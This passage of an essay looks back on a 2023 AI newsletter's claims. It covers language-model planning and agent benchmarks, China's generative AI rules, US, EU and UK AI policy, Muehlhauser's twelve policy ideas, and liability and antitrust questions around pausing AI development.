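Mowshowitz replied that people do this a lot too. Game designers choose names that make intuitive sense because players struggle otherwise, and people facing an abstract problem often start by naming its parts. He wanted to see how far human scores dropped before taking comfort in GPT-4's failure, and he predicted a large drop.

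The request was reasonable, but the answer would not have settled much. If people also did badly, that would make GPT-4 more like a person but no better at planning. Given time, people can also work around the disguised names by writing down what each one stands for. Kambhampati's group tested 50 people on the ordinary version, and 39 produced a valid plan, but that doesn't test the prediction about disguised names.

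Later models planned better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of ordinary puzzles that needed 20 to 40 moves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models.

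Kambhampati was right that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words, and Mowshowitz was right to take little comfort from this weakness, which shrank quickly. These tests gave the models the problems directly, so the improvement came from the models themselves.

### Better models or better wrappers

The evidence on agents is more mixed, because wrappers did turn out to matter. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, 300 real software problems to fix. It fixed 2.7% when it had to write each repair in one go from files retrieved by a search. It fixed 11% when it worked in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% with commands the researchers had designed for language models. This large gain from the same model supports Mowshowitz's view that Fan's verdict was premature, although the agent was still unreliable, failing on about four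 in five problems.

Newer models made a bigger difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the software tasks they can finish half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The figure was around five minutes for GPT-4 and, in February 2026, around 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The later estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, but even the low end is about 70 times GPT-4's figure. METR used fairly simple, general-purpose wrappers, so most of the gain must have come from the models.

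Stronger models have appeared since. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on a simulated computer desktop, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. (These are the times the agents take, so they aren't comparable with METR's.) OpenAI improved the wrapper at the same launch and says the two changes together made web tasks 1.9 times as fast, which doesn't separate the model's effect from the wrapper's. A customer's comment in the same announcement is better evidence of the model's own effect. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, put GPT-6 Astra into their existing wrapper and reported better results "right out of the box", though a launch announcement is likely to feature satisfied customers.

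Early users were impressed too. Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model deploying and debugging whole systems in one attempt and directing other agents. The trial used more than 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. But Altman said at Stanford that language models still seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgment.

Fan's narrower claim has therefore held up well. He said that prompting would not make a *frozen* GPT-4 reliable, and that the likely remedy was further training. Companies have since trained their models on long, multi-step tasks, including tool use, so much of what AutoGPT was meant to add from outside is now built into the models.

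This also makes Hammond's distinction between stronger models and wider use less clear. The training that made agents work was at first a small addition to existing models, so much of it could have continued under a pause limited to the largest training runs.

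## What governments drafted and what became of it

Mowshowitz's other evidence that a slowdown was possible was China's draft rules for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released them for comment on 11 April 2023. Mowshowitz expected them to be a huge barrier to Chinese developers "if enforced even a little".

### China's draft and the final measures

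Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the whole draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 5 made anyone offering a generative AI service, including companies that only sold other developers access to a model, responsible for its output as the producer of the content. Article 6 required a security assessment before any public release. Article 7 required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Taken literally, this last requirement was close to a ban, because language models learn from vast amounts of web text, which is full of opinions and mistakes, and nobody can vouch for all of it.

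Mowshowitz took the draft, despite its ideological purpose, as a sign that China would be "an eager partner in a negotiation." He reasoned that China had its own motives for slowing AI down, was behind in the economic race anyway, and feared the wrong AI more than it wanted the right one.

He had noted that the draft might change, and it did. In July the government issued interim measures, which took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the translation of those measures in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

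| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
| Responsibility for output | Provider answers as the content's producer | Much the same |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Training data | Providers ensure truth and objectivity | Providers take effective measures to increase them |
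| Security assessment | Before any public service | For services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Correct and report it, with no deadline |
| Users' real names | Required | No such clause |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, suspension, fines up to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, no fines |

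The final measures kept the provider's responsibility but replaced the impossible demands with duties to try to meet them. The change of scope matters most for a pause, because Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size without breaking these rules. New articles encourage innovation, shared computing resources and public collections of training data. Seven agencies issued the measures, including the ministries for science and industry, which suggests that officials who wanted growth had a say.

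Companies still released generative AI services after the measures took effect. Baidu and several others opened their chatbots to the public about two weeks later, at the end of August 2023, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

By 2026 the best open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, were Chinese. A Mozilla report put them four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that the gap could widen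 to as much as nine months because of American export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output), but does not name Beijing's content rules as a cause.

The rules may still have held Chinese companies back, since nobody knows how those companies would have done without them. Success abroad is also weak evidence about the effect of domestic rules, because a company can publish a model for foreigners to download without offering a service in mainland China. Still, there is little sign of the severe self-imposed handicap that Mowshowitz expected.

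His inference about negotiation has held up better. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. China also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"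 for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

People who said China would never discuss the subject were therefore wrong. But the two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, and neither has promised to train fewer or smaller models. The talks also came after China had relaxed its draft and nearly caught up, so the draft's severity probably didn't make them possible.

### Washington's two initiatives

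American officials started two initiatives in the same week as China's draft. On 13 April Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation with four guardrails. The first three would require companies to disclose who had trained a system and for whom, where its data came from, and how it arrived at its answers. The fourth, "Protect", would align systems with American values. Independent experts would also test systems before release.

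Schumer and three other senators hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn, as the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* recounts. In May 2024 they published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the lawmaking to Senate committees. Congress did not pass a law containing the four guardrails.

The other initiative came from the Commerce Department, which asked the public on 11 April how audits and certification could show that AI systems were trustworthy. It received more than 1,400 comments. Its March 2024 report recommended compulsory independent audits for high-risk AI, but the federal government did not introduce them.

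The most substantial federal step was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, even though polls had consistently shown support for more regulation.

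### Europe's missing category

In AI #8, Mowshowitz complained that the European Union was regulating AI only "at the application layer". The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. Mowshowitz concluded that a developer could escape the law by making its AI general-purpose. He also noted a warning from AI Now, a research institute, that developers might shed all responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

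This was somewhat overstated. An employer using a general-purpose model to screen applicants would still have had to follow the high-risk rules, and the member states had proposed some duties for general-purpose systems in December 2022. But Mowshowitz was right that the Commission's draft did nothing about the training of powerful models.

The final Act, in force since August 2024, filled much of this gap. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

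In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. By late 2026 the EU's rules for the strongest models were in force and many of its rules for applications were still to come, almost the reverse of the arrangement Mowshowitz had complained about.

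### Britain's taskforce

Britain went from light regulation to government testing within months. In its white paper of 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public, the government proposed no new regulator and asked existing ones to apply five broad principles. In mid-April the investor Ian Hogarth called in a *Financial Times* essay for a slower race to "God-like AI". Mowshowitz liked the term because "artificial general intelligence" makes people picture a digital human with modest advantages, but he found Hogarth's proposals, such as international coordination, fairly standard. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on 24 April and made Hogarth its chair in June. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with their developers' cooperation but cannot block a release.

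### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

The most detailed American proposal in AI #8 was *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023). Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI policy at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board. He stressed that the ideas were his personal opinions, that none had been scrutinized enough, and that any of them could prove harmful. He thought the United States generally over-regulates, but made an exception for AI because many experts in the field think it could cause human extinction.

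California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is often the closest existing measure. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Muehlhauser's idea | Nearest US measure in force, December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Export controls on frontier models | None known; the Commerce Department dropped a rule on model weights in May 2025 |
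| Security features on advanced chips | None known |
| Track advanced chips, license big clusters | Export licences for chips; none known for domestic clusters |
| Licence to develop frontier models | None known |
| Information security | SB 53: developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights |
| Testing and independent evaluation | SB 53: developers publish their risk assessments; no compulsory audit |
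| Fund alignment and evaluation research | General federal research grants |
| Fund defensive security research | General federal cybersecurity grants |
| Antitrust safe harbour | No exemption; a 1993 law limits damages for registered joint research |
| Incident reporting | SB 53: developers report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |
| Developer liability | Ordinary injury law; California's AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
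| Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | None known |

The duties now in force mostly require developers to disclose information. Most of the ideas with no counterpart among them would let a government hold a model back. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that slowing AI in 2023 mattered less than being able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which he thought was still to come, and that most of his ideas would help with that. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues similarly for avoiding overregulation in the short term while strengthening government.

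Tyler Cowen replied in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, since the need for regulatory consent has hardly slowed new iPhones. But he saw the chip features as a step toward "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned", and predicted that they would drive activity underground. He also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list. If the danger was so great, he asked, why keep government subsidies for AI, and why not shut down high-skilled immigration too?

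Mowshowitz thought all twelve ideas would do more good than harm, and accused Cowen of arguing in bad faith. Cowen had asked whether he would still be able to bring in a computer from Mexico, and Mowshowitz answered that of course he would. Muehlhauser had limited the proposal to cutting-edge chips. Cowen's worry about ordinary computers was exaggerated but had some basis, because such limits can widen. In October 2023 the US government tightened its export rules enough to cover Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090.

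Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen that governments should stop using subsidies to encourage the training of larger models. Muehlhauser had already written in his footnotes that he had come to suspect subsidies for chip-making and AI research did more harm than good. Cowen's complaint about modelling is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz called it a non-sequitur, but elsewhere in AI #8 he admitted he had no idea how to produce a useful cost-benefit analysis of existential risk.

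### Who pays for an extinction

Liability appealed to people who otherwise disliked regulation. AI #8 quotes Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, on how factories became safer around 1900. He concluded that the law should put liability on whoever can fix the root cause of a danger, preferably a large organisation with money to spend on safety. The law could also require insurance, so that companies pay for a risk before anything goes wrong.

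Mowshowitz thought this sensible for ordinary harms and useless for existential ones, because no insurer or government could pay for an extinction. The difficulty begins well before extinction. If a company is worth W and has a probability p of causing harm H, its expected bill is at most

p × min(H, W).

If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, its expected liability is $100 million, as it should be. A 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage should carry an expected liability of $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than $500 billion, so its expected liability is only $5 billion. For extinction it is zero, because nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz concluded that compulsory insurance would either outlaw any AI that posed an existential threat or give companies a reason to care only about small harms.

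He went too far in saying that liability would do "absolutely zero good" against existential risk, because some precautions reduce both ordinary harm and existential risk. If developers were liable for negligent security, as Muehlhauser suggested, they would have a reason to protect dangerous models from theft. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, later proposed extra damages when an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been too large to insure. But that would work only if a survivable accident came first and a court could estimate how much worse it might have been.

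Cowen opposed holding the supplier of such a general technology liable. Mowshowitz thought he might be right, since the supplier must be at fault for some damage but not all of it. California's AB 316 doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a model's developer and a company that builds a product on it.

### The antitrust safe harbour

Mowshowitz emphasized the antitrust idea. Companies often claimed that competition law or their duty to shareholders prevented them from acting responsibly. He thought these fears "highly overblown" and did not expect anyone to bring an antitrust action against companies for cooperating to keep everyone alive. But because the fears still discouraged cooperation, he wanted the government to explicitly permit it and to protect companies from shareholder lawsuits.

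The antitrust case over company leaders' public support for a slowdown, which the Associated Press reported in September 2026, came from chatbot subscribers, not the government. If Mowshowitz's prediction covered private lawsuits, it was wrong. American law lets customers sue over antitrust violations and collect three times their losses if they win. The suit may still fail, however, because leaders who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything.

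The lawsuit strengthens his case for explicit permission, though a narrow safe harbour might not be enough for a pause. The pause letter asked competitors to agree to delay better products, which looks much more like what antitrust law exists to prevent than sharing test results does. A government moratorium, the letter's fallback, would largely avoid the problem because companies would be obeying the law. In a November 2026 US Chamber of Commerce publication, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

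### Hammond's two kinds of progress

Hammond wanted to spread existing models quickly and build stronger ones slowly, but he thought society was doing the reverse. An AI doctor would face regulation and lawsuits, while for someone building a dangerously powerful model "the only barrier is $$$".

In the United States this is still mostly right. The table shows no known requirement for permission to train a frontier model, whereas a company generally needs Food and Drug Administration clearance to sell AI software that diagnoses disease. Illinois has banned AI therapy. But money is no longer the only barrier. SB 53 applies specifically to developers of the strongest models, although its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Export controls also limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, however much they are willing to pay.

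Europe fits Hammond's description less well than it did, because its rules for the strongest models are in force while many of its rules for applications are on hold. China fits it best, because its final measures regulate chatbots offered to the public but not the training of stronger models.
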